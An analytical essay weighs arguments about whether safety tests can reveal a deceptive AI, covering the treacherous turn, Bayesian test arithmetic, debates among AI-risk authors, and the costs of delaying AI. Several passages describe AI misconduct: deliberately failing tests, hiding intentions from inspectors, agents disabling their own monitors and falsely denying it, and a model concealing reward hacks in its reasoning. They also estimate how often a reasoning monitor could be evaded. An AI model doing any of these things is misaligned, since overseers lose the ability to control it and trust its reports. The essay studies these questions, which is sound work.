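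Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how testing could fail with an AI. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and reveals hostile goals once nobody can stop it. "Hostile" here means only that its goals would eventually lead it to act against us, so the pi machine would qualify. The reasoning runs:

1. The AI has a goal that its developers would not approve of.
2. It works out that they are testing it, and that they would change it or delete it if they knew about the goal.
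3. Behaving well therefore serves the goal for now.
4. The developers release it and trust it with more and more. Once it is strong enough to win, it has no further reason to behave.

A friendly AI would behave well in the tests, and so would this one.

Bostrom adds that the AI might "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests" so that nobody worries about its progress. It might even let its programmers destroy it if it predicts that they will build a successor with a similar goal. The programmers could watch its internal workings, but an AI that suspected this might adjust its thinking. Bostrom allows that the thought of deceiving people might be visible briefly when the AI first has it, but suggests that the AI might quickly hide that too.

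Each variation makes some sense on its own, but together they mean that no evidence could reassure us, since good conduct, poor performance, acceptance of shutdown and innocent-looking thoughts could all be part of a plan to deceive us. A sufficiently intelligent AI could pass any test that a critic proposes.

### A borrowed argument about God

Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this reasoning with a move in the philosophy of religion. A God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good would presumably allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that because no greater good seems to require the deer's pain, probably none does, and so such a God probably doesn't exist.

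Sceptical theists reject the inference from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". They hold that people know only a small part of what is good and bad and of how one depends on the other, so our failure to see a reason for the deer's suffering is no evidence that God lacks one. Bostrom rejects a very similar inference, from "seems friendly" to "is friendly". In both cases, a critic cites something we can observe, and the reply is that a far greater mind may have purposes we can't see.

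Danaher, a legal scholar, writes that he is sympathetic to concerns about AI and wants to debug the argument. He worries that sceptical theism undermines our confidence in ordinary moral judgments. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Obviously you should untie the child and call an ambulance. But if any suffering may serve a greater good that you can't see, you have no grounds for confidence that helping is right. The philosophers who press this objection still think you should help, so they think the example shows that something is wrong with sceptical theism.

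### Absurd, or far more alarming?

Applied to AI, the objection can lead to either of two opposite conclusions.

One view is that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd and needs revising. If an AI could hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. Danaher, writing in 2015, gives the examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which might have been hiding their intelligence until we let them onto the roads and into hospitals. He compares this suspicion with David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. We sensibly ignore that point in everyday life, even though Hume was right in a sense. On this view, AI may still be dangerous and may deceive us, but careful testing remains a good way to find out.

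The opposite conclusion is that Bostrom should have been far more alarmed. Our sense of what is absurd comes from the few kinds of mind and machine that we know, and a superintelligence might consider plans that would never occur to us. If we should take that possibility seriously, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn. Pointing to the benefits of AI doesn't help, because a treacherous AI would also provide benefits until it no longer needed to. Danaher leaves open which conclusion is correct.

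The comparison with Hume is a weak point in the case for absurdity. Hume's doubt applies equally to everything, whereas the doubt about AI arises because a hostile AI would have a motive to pass safety tests. People often allow for such motives without giving up on testing. For example, a restaurant owner who knows when the hygiene inspector is coming will clean the kitchen the night before, so inspectors arrive unannounced.

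The alarming conclusion about how we should treat every AI doesn't follow just from what an AI could do. We also need some estimate of how likely the deception is. Danaher says in a footnote that an infinitesimal chance of catastrophe would not deserve serious attention, though a chance of 5% or 10% might.

### What counts as possible?

He traces the disagreement to what he calls modal standards, meaning what people must show before claiming that something is possible or probable for a superintelligence. He thinks the standard in this debate may be absurdly low, but he does not propose a replacement.

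IBM's Watson could have been secretly plotting without any logical contradiction, and for all anyone knows, the laws of physics would let some program on Watson's computers do it. But nothing about how IBM built Watson to answer quiz questions suggests that it could form a long-term plan and hide it. If "possible" means "free of contradiction", we have to take the plot seriously, along with an AI that is inherently incapable of lying. We can dismiss the plot if "possible" means "within reach of this system, given its design and abilities".

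By the stricter standard, the answer changes as AI does. In 2015, it was absurd to suspect a quiz program of hiding its abilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on one of the company's newest models, included a section headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. It is now ordinary to check whether a model notices that it is being tested and whether it does badly on purpose.

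Perfect deception is much harder than ordinary deception, and the claim that an AI could achieve it should have to meet the same standard as other claims about AI capability. The AI would need to behave as a friendly AI would in situations it had never met, and leave no readable trace of the deception in its workings. It would also have to be good at this from the start. Children lie badly for years before they lie well, and an AI that went through a similar stage during training would give itself away.

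A deceptive AI must eventually stop behaving well if it is to do any harm, so at some point it has to judge that an opportunity is real. If its developers regularly stage false opportunities, such as an internet connection that appears to have been left unsecured by mistake, it must either pass up real ones or risk taking a false one. A superintelligence might be able to tell the difference every time, but its intelligence alone doesn't establish this, because the ability also depends on what it could learn from inside a closed environment that others control.

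### Twenty tests

A calculation shows how much depends on the word "perfectly". Suppose we start with a 10% probability that an AI is hostile. A friendly AI passes each safety test 99% of the time, because it occasionally blunders. A hostile AI passes with probability $h$. If the tests are independent, the probability that the AI is hostile after it has passed $n$ of them is

$$\frac{0.1\,h^n}{0.1\,h^n + 0.9 \times 0.99^n}.$$

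If hostile AIs are good enough at deception to pass each test 80% of the time, the chance of passing twenty in a row is about 1.2% for a hostile AI and 82% for a friendly one. Twenty passes then lower the probability that an AI is hostile from 10% to about 0.16%. If hostile AIs deceive perfectly and always pass, twenty passes raise that probability from 10% to about 12%, because friendly AIs sometimes fail.

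If hostile AIs never fail safety tests, a spotless record makes it slightly more likely that an AI is hostile, because friendly AIs sometimes fail. Even more oddly, a single failure would prove that the AI is friendly. Nobody would be relieved to hear that a model had tried to sabotage its testers, so it seems that nobody really believes that all hostile AIs would be perfect deceivers.

It is more reasonable to be unsure how well hostile AIs would deceive us. If we divide the 10% into 9 percentage points for hostile AIs that pass each test 80% of the time and 1 point for perfect deceivers, twenty passes reduce the probability of hostility to about 1.5%. Perfect deceivers account for nine-tenths of what remains. The tests nearly rule out the imperfect deceivers but cannot detect the perfect ones, so the probability stays above 1.4% however many more tests the AI passes. Someone who began by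 giving perfect deceivers 8 points instead of 1 would still be very worried after the same twenty tests.

Independence between tests matters just as much. Suppose instead that 80% of hostile AIs recognise every test and always pass, while the other 20% recognise none and always fail. A hostile AI still has an 80% chance of passing any one test. But the first pass lowers the probability of hostility only to 8.2%, and after twenty passes it is 9.8%, because the later tests catch no hostile AI that the first one missed. Twenty versions of one test provide little more evidence than one, and developers would learn more from a few tests that an AI would have to defeat in different ways.

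Nobody knows the true value of $h$, but researchers can try to measure it. They can train some models to hide a hostile goal, mix them with ordinary models, and see how many get past testers who don't know which are which. A model trained to lie for an experiment may be easier to catch than one that developed a hostile goal by itself, so the result could be too optimistic, but it would still be better than assuming 80% or 100%.

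### Cookies, poison and dragons

Someone who thinks that any well-behaved AI may be a perfect deceiver never has to change their mind because of a test result. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this kind of criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world through their work, so they have a stake in the answer.

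Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask them for a theory that also makes predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider its friendliness weak evidence, since an AI that calls itself friendly "was trained over and over and over until it said that sort of thing."

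Barnett and colleagues answer by comparing an AI that behaves well to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous, may be planning to poison everyone, or may have any of many other motives. Without specific evidence of a plot, we think poisoning is implausible. They say we should also think it implausible that the AI is deceiving us unless we have specific evidence that it is.

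But we eat the colleague's cookies because we know from long experience that poisoners are extremely rare. If one colleague in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners always bring delicious-looking cookies, seeing the cookies doesn't make poison any less likely. We have much less experience of AI, and unlike the colleague, it has been trained with rewards for friendly gestures. The analogy assumes a very low starting probability that an AI is deceptive, which is what the two sides disagree about.

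Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a starting probability. They say that most of the possible goals that lead an AI to act nice would turn out badly once the AI pursued them as hard as it could. As with the orthogonality thesis, we can't learn which goals training tends to produce by counting the possible ones.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret bad behaviour by AIs. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites cases of blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and antisemitism as signs that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. But humans can be treacherous, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

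It can be correct to count bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, though it may look unfair. In the example where hostile AIs pass 80% of the time, failing one test raises the probability of hostility from 10% to 69%, while passing one lowers it only to 8.2%. A failure changes the probability more because failures are rarer. But if a failure would raise the probability, a pass must lower it at least a little, because the probability before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky and Soares write that friendliness is "not very much evidence", which is consistent with this rule. A pessimist who counted every scandal but gave friendliness no weight at all would break it.

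Their main answer on testing is to distinguish AIs too weak to kill us or resist correction from later AIs that would succeed if they tried. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they place an AI one can safely test in "a different regime" from one that could kill everybody, much as a spacecraft that works on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the break should be so clean. Barnett and colleagues compare the middle ground to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can find and fix problems.

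The supplement replies that if you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew, because once fully mature they would act together to kill you. Barnett and colleagues say that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. The analogy also works only if young dragons show no hostility. If some of them burned their keepers when half-grown, slow growth would help a great deal. So the middle stage protects us only if AIs with bad goals tend to misbehave visibly before they can win, and people act on what they see.

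Another reader of the essay replied that an argument about future systems can be sound before there is any data. If a person can think of a way to deceive a trainer, a more capable AI may think of it too. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, though we can't infer from it how likely the AI is to do so. The same reader complained that when researchers get a model to deceive someone, critics call the experiment artificial. Anyone who demands evidence but rejects every experiment as artificial also holds an unfalsifiable view.

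### A wiser mind must have its reasons

Optimists can protect their view in the same way by applying the sceptical theist's reasoning to harm. Suppose a superintelligence managing a city's electricity cuts off a hospital. An optimist might say that it sees much further than we do, so it must have had a good reason, perhaps to prevent a larger blackout.

Danaher mentions a belief that would support this version, though he does not discuss the version itself. He has some sympathy for a cautious form of the argument from moral truth, and he notes that the theologian Richard Swinburne thought omniscience might imply perfect goodness. Someone who is already certain that great intelligence makes an AI good will conclude that any harm it does must be for the best.

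The arithmetic is the same as for the tests. Suppose again that the probability that the AI is hostile is 10%, and that in a given year a hostile AI would cut off a hospital's power with a probability of 5%, and a friendly one with a probability of 0.1%. If the AI cuts the power, the probability that it is hostile rises to about 85%. But if we assume that a friendly superintelligence would cut the power just as often as a hostile one, for reasons we can't imagine, the probability stays at 10%. If we reason this way about every harmful act, nothing the AI does can be evidence that it is hostile.

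The hospital's staff face the same problem as the walker who finds the child. If they trust the AI's hidden reasons, they have no grounds for starting the emergency generator, since that might spoil the AI's plan. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help either. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg, whom Danaher cites, argues that sceptical theism leaves us unable to tell whether God is lying to us. Similarly, an AI that may have good reasons for any harm may also have good reasons to lie to us.

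A wiser mind sometimes has reasons that others can't understand. A dog, for example, has no idea why the vet is hurting it. Chess players trust a program that gives away its queen because they have seen such programs win thousands of games, with results that were plain to everyone, and not just because the program is reputed to be intelligent. An optimist can reasonably defer to an AI where people have been able to check how its earlier surprising actions turned out, but that would not justify deferring to it the first time it interferes with a hospital.

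Careful optimists don't defend the extreme version of their argument, and careful pessimists don't claim that every AI is a perfect deceiver. Someone who accepted both extremes would learn nothing from an AI's behavior, because any kind act might be deceptive and any cruel act might be wise.

### What models conceal now

Existing models conceal things, though far from perfectly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI made public in October. On 3 October, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor from a program it was moving, to match the version it was copying. The agent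 then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too determined to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

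The false denial was poor deception, since anyone who looked at the program could see that the monitor was gone. It is hard to fit into a patient plan for world domination. Still, over-persistence explains the removal better than it explains the denial. An over-persistent agent should remove a monitor only when it gets in the way of the task, while an agent that wants to avoid being watched should also remove one that doesn't. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

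Concealment can also increase without any lie. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the company's full report. The run was small and formed no part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

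If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model needn't have intended to hide anything, because mentioning a shortcut led to a penalty, and training discourages whatever leads to a penalty.

This result supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about friendly words. Once developers train a model on what it says about itself, its statements become less reliable evidence of what it does. The result also weakens the objection that such claims can't be tested, because the run could have had a different outcome.

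These results give little support to the idea of perfect deception, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts and Google could detect the others by examining the solutions. If a monitor read only the reasoning and caught every shortcut the model mentioned, a model that took five shortcuts, each with an independent chance of going unmentioned, would escape it about once in 57,000 times at the 11.2% rate and about once in 156 times at the 36.4% rate. The higher rate makes the monitor hundreds of times easier to evade, but it would still usually catch a model that kept taking shortcuts.

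Developers can also miss an ability that would help a model deceive them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it did not yet exist. Optimists may find it reassuring that no current model scores as high, so this skill doesn't automatically grow as models improve.

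Models already hide things from the people who supervise them, so pessimists can no longer be accused of inventing the danger. But the concealment so far has been partial and often clumsy, as one would expect if AIs go through a stage of deceiving badly, which perfect deception would have to skip. Pessimists will point out, correctly, that we hear only about the attempts that failed. This means a record of clumsy lies can't rule out skilful ones, but it isn't evidence that skilful ones exist.

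Suppose that reports of models concealing things stop in a few years. Optimists will say that training has made the models honest, and pessimists will say that it has taught them to hide things better. The lack of reports alone would fit both views. To find out who was right, developers would need tests that they had never used in training, and evidence that those tests still caught models that researchers had deliberately taught to deceive.

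## Must a warning meet the same standard as a reassurance?

Suppose one engineer says a dam may burst tonight, and another says it will hold. The town can act on the warning without being sure it is right, because moving people out for a night does far less harm than a flood. It needs more to rely on the reassurance, namely good reason to think the second engineer has considered every serious way the dam could fail. If he checked the concrete but not the ground underneath, his report isn't enough. Some pessimists therefore object to any rule that treats the two sides alike. They say they need only show a real possibility of disaster, while optimists have to rule it out.

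Häggström argues that the possibility of a superintelligence discovering morality and obeying it lowers the risk of catastrophe but doesn't remove it, because nobody can be certain either way. An optimist who relies on this possibility alone therefore has to be nearly certain that it would happen, which is a higher standard than the doubt a pessimist needs. Häggström adds that he is not making a Pascal's Wager argument, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else.

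### How much risk is enough?

That depends on what the precaution costs. If it costs 1 unit and fully averts a loss of 100, and the loss has probability $p$, the precaution pays on average when

$$100p > 1,$$

which means whenever the risk exceeds 1%. At a risk of 3% it saves 3 units on average for every 1 it costs. In 97 cases out of 100 the disaster would not have happened anyway, but the precaution was still worth buying.

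Anyone who advises against this precaution has to show that the risk from all sources together is below 1%. Suppose there are ten independent ways for things to go wrong, each with a probability of 0.2%. The chance that at least one happens is about 2%, and ruling out four of them still leaves about 1.2%.

The warning has to clear the 1% threshold too. Almost any danger is possible by the loosest standard of possibility Danaher discusses, and a town that spent 1 unit on each one would soon have nothing left. The threshold rises when a precaution costs more or works less well. A precaution that costs 1 unit but removes only a tenth of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%, and one that costs 30 units and removes all of the risk is worthwhile only if it is above 30%.

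### Designing for the worst case

Engineers often build for conditions they don't expect, such as when a town raises its sea wall to withstand the worst storm in a thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to take a similar attitude to AI, and Mowshowitz's *Book Review* sets out the parallels they draw. Nobody can fix a space probe after launch, so it has to work the first time. The Chernobyl disaster shows the danger of fast processes, narrow margins and feedback loops. In computer security, an attacker looks for the one case in billions where the defences fail, so a system that is safe in ordinary use may not be safe enough.

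Security differs from building sea walls because an attacker looks for the weakest point and a storm does not. A flaw that would show up by chance once in a billion times is negligible until somebody capable looks for it. Applying this reasoning to AI means treating the AI as an attacker. That may be a sensible assumption for designers, just as programmers assume that somebody will try to break in, but making it for the sake of a safe design is not evidence that the AI will be hostile.

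### From possible to nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on a small risk. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Some people thought he was arguing from a small chance of enormous harm, which he flatly denies in a footnote.

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 90% is giving all the ways of avoiding it a combined chance of only 10%. They have to rule out the alternatives just as much as an optimist who claims to be 90% sure of safety. A town can evacuate over a 5% chance that a dam will burst, but an engineer who says the dam will almost certainly burst has to explain why it won't hold.

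Soares's reason is that many things have to go right. Among others, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody must leak the technology. Suppose there are ten such conditions, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, all ten hold with probability

$$0.7^{10} \approx 3\%.$$

But they may all depend on how competent people turn out to be. Suppose there is an even chance that people are competent, in which case each condition holds 98% of the time, and that otherwise each holds 42% of the time. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the probability that all ten hold is now

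$$0.5 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.42^{10} \approx 41\%.$$

Soares accepts that the conditions are correlated and that our chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's competence is low, and cites the US government's early response to COVID, including its ban on private testing. The same government also helped get vaccines approved within a year, so the pandemic is mixed evidence about competence.

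A commenter on Soares's post objected that it never states one of its premises, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating us. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with the example of Go. Only a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. He calls this a strong hint, not a proof, which seems right. Go shows how quickly a machine can surpass human skill, but playing it doesn't require building factories or waiting for experiments, as defeating humanity might.

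Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes several ways the future could turn out if the argument for disaster has a gap. For example, AIs might work to make a supermarket chain profitable without trying to control everything that affects its profits. Or their values might differ from ours no more than people's values differ from each other's. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

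Grace offers these as gaps that someone may be able to fill. Someone who only wants to give a warning can leave them open. But if each of the two possibilities had an independent 10% chance of coming true, and either would save us, the chance of disaster could be at most 81%.

People are also often wrong when they are nearly certain. Scott Alexander reported on his old blog, Slate Star Codex, that people who say they are 99% sure of a trivia answer are wrong about 20% of the time. Forecasting AI is presumably harder than answering trivia, and the same caution applies equally to an optimist who puts the risk at one in a million.

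### "Don't drink that!"

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of their online supplement. They say the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison to their lips. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save your friend, but you wouldn't stop to mention it.

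You would be right to shout even if you thought the vial was probably harmless, so the example is a good defence of loud warnings. It doesn't support the further claim, on the same page, that AI killing everyone is "overwhelmingly more likely" than AI keeping us alive. We are confident about poison because people have drunk it before. The book's own example of an easy prediction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that a lottery ticket will lose, and we can be confident of that because we know roughly how many tickets there are. We have neither past cases of superintelligence nor a count of the possibilities, so the confidence has to come entirely from the argument.

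*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* offers another defence, that the book argues everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. People often argue for a conclusion without giving a probability. But a flat prediction rules out the alternatives even more firmly than a 90% one, and omitting the number doesn't make them easier to rule out.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED* criticizes the book for moving between the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it at all. The second claim also requires that nobody finds better techniques in time. Yudkowsky set himself a demanding standard for such claims in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He wrote that propositions about the future that seem forced "should be relatively rare" because the future is hard to predict, and he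 evidently thinks this is one of the rare cases.

Mowshowitz would add "probably" to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but still thinks it highly unwise to build superintelligence under anything like present conditions. William MacAskill thinks the extra confidence does make a difference to what people should do. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gives 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and says people should respond to such a risk by pursuing many partial measures at once. He asks how anyone can be so sure that these measures will all be insufficient and that only a global moratorium would help.

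Some invented costs show what is at stake. Let disaster cost 100, as before. Partial measures cost 1 and halve the risk, while a moratorium costs 30 and removes it. The expected costs are:

| Risk of disaster | Do nothing | Partial measures | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 11 | 30 |
| 90% | 90 | 46 | 30 |

The partial measures are worth adopting at any risk above 2%, but the moratorium is the better choice only above 58%. If the partial measures removed only a tenth of the risk, the moratorium would be better from about 32%. A small risk is therefore enough to justify some action, but which action is best depends on the size of the risk and how well each measure works.

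A commenter reversed MacAskill's question and asked why we should be confident that the partial measures *will* be enough. That is a fair question to ask someone who says a moratorium is unnecessary because alignment is under control. But MacAskill thinks the measures might help a lot, which doesn't require confidence that they will be enough or that they won't.

An extreme view may also be worth stating even if it is wrong. Häggström (2024) finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but approves of him saying how hard he believes alignment is. If Yudkowsky pretended to agree with a more comfortable consensus, others would lose the benefit of his decades of work on the problem, and a developer might release an AI that only looked safe. This is a reason for him to report his estimate honestly, and for others to give it some weight without adopting it.

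### What waiting costs

Optimists issue a warning too, that people will die if AI is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

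His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If building it kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

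or when $x$ is below about 97%. Few people would swap 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400, and Bostrom's later models allow for this by giving extra years less weight the longer a life already is.

He also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the basic version, 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year is worth the deaths when the risk is 50%, because it removes about 5 percentage points, but not when the risk is 10%, because it removes only one. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

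The result is sensitive to the death rate, and 2.5% looks too high for the near future. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate people should wait until the risk is down to about 6%. (The rate would rise over time, because the model counts only people alive now, and they are getting older.)

Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that the calculation counts only people now alive and leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also objects that most people would not accept anything like these odds in return for a very long life, and he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.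 He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could push research into secret programmes, let computing power pile up so that progress jumps when the pause ends, or require totalitarian enforcement. Worst-case thinking has to cover the precaution as well as the danger, because if a bare possibility of disaster were enough for a warning, each of these possibilities would be enough for a warning against pausing.

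### Can we have the medicine without the danger?

Bostrom's model treats the risk and the medical benefit as separate numbers, so a reader could combine a life expectancy of 1,400 years with a risk of 1%. That combination needs a defence, because the knowledge an AI would need to regrow an Alzheimer's patient's lost neurons would also make a hostile AI more likely to succeed, even though it wouldn't make the AI more likely to be hostile.

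Suppose the chance that the AI is hostile is 20%. If it is only strong enough to win one time in ten, the risk is 2%, and if it is certain to win, the risk is 20%. Bostrom's conclusion survives this correction easily, since 20% is far below 97%, and he does not assume that the AI is safe. But someone who keeps the risk low by assuming a weaker AI has to assume weaker medicine as well. If the medicine added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be

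$$1 - \frac{40}{60} \approx 33\%.$$

The optimist can't take the 97% from the strong AI and the 2% from the weak one.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence is successfully launched. Perhaps a superintelligence could predict a drug's effects well enough to make trials unnecessary, but a hostile AI could then use the same shortcut.

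A ten-year wait for the treatments would hardly affect the simple model, lowering the 97% only to about 96%. The wait matters more for the choice between getting the medicine from a superintelligence and from something weaker, because the superintelligence has less of an advantage if both have to go through trials. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would make a much longer delay worthwhile. In his example, treatments cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, and it might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

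Pessimists have to accept the same link between medicine and danger. If a superintelligence would know enough biology to kill everyone, an aligned one would probably know enough to save many of the 170,000 people who die each day. A long delay would then do far more harm than a minor precaution. Pessimists can still defend it by arguing that the risk is very high, or that even a small reduction in risk may justify a long wait because of all the generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

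## Which consistency requirements should both sides accept?

Some appeals to superior intelligence are obviously sound. Anyone who plays chess against Stockfish 17, one of the strongest programs, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. If you could always predict its next move, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does. As a player gets stronger, we become more sure of the result even though its moves become harder to predict. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page from an online guide to AI alignment, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind much greater than ours and was told by an editor that no one could.

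Our confidence about the result doesn't come from our guesses about the moves. Imagine playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, and writing down at every turn how likely it is to make each possible move. A second machine picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but you would expect to beat only the second. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably a blunder.

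The difference is what you know about the player. You know Deep Blue's goal, because its programmers built it to win, and you know the domain, which is 64 squares and fixed rules. Chess programs also have a record of success. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, by 2016 nobody had beaten a top program for almost a decade. The prediction can also be wrong. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he couldn't tell Kasparov's moves from a lesser grandmaster's. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss would count against that prediction.

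Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to the real world in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their online supplement. They write that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will get wherever it is steering. But people disagree about where a superintelligence would be steering, nobody can list the rules of the world as they can for chess, and no superintelligence has a track record. The domain matters even for chess programs. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset it. The inference may still work for a superintelligence, but anyone who makes it needs arguments in place of the missing knowledge.

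### Six requirements

Anyone who argues from an AI's superior intelligence, for whatever conclusion, should:

1. Use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout.
2. Support the AI's motive separately from its ability.
3. Apply one level of capability, at one date, to attack, defence and benefit.
4. Having granted the AI a hard task, grant it any task shown to be easier.
5. State the time, resources and information that the AI would need.
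6. Name an observation that would count against the claim.

An argument's premises can all be true and its conclusion false if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. Müller and Cannon made this objection to the argument for catastrophe. Other words can shift in the same way. Grace points out that companies have a reason to build "goal-directed" systems in the sense that they get a job done. The argument for catastrophe, however, depends on systems that seize every opportunity to advance a goal. A robot could tidy your house by following a huge number of if-then rules without having any tendency to look for new ways to make the world tidier.

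Motive is easy to overlook in chess because chess programs always play to win. If programmers reversed how Stockfish scores positions, the same search would help it lose. It would be just as skilled, but anyone who predicted a win from its skill alone would be wrong.

The rule about capability and dates exists because the result of a contest depends on the gap between the two sides. Buterin objected that *AI 2027* raised one side's capabilities and left the other's roughly unchanged. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist would easily outpace a painter from 2015, but might have little advantage over someone with an image generator in late 2022. So a future AI should be compared with people who have the best tools of that time. A pessimist who thinks people won't have those tools, or won't be able to trust them, has to say why. An optimist who expects doctors to have wonderful tools has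 to expect criminals to have them too, or explain what would stop criminals from getting them.

### Easier for whom?

A drug designer has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. An optimist who assumes an AI can design new medicines must therefore accept that it knows much of what a poisoner needs to know. Similarly, a pessimist who assumes an AI can manipulate a whole cabinet of ministers must accept that it has a good grasp of what people want, and can't consistently assume it would misunderstand a simple instruction. In both cases one task is part of the other, which is the best evidence available that it is the easier of the two.

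If one task isn't part of another, any claim about which one AI will master first needs an argument, and human experience is a poor guide. Computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could reliably clear a table. Moral insight isn't part of engineering in the way that toxicology is part of drug design. You can design a bridge without deciding whether it is right to knock down the houses in its way. Perhaps that decision is easier for people than designing the bridge, but nobody has shown that it is easier for an AI.

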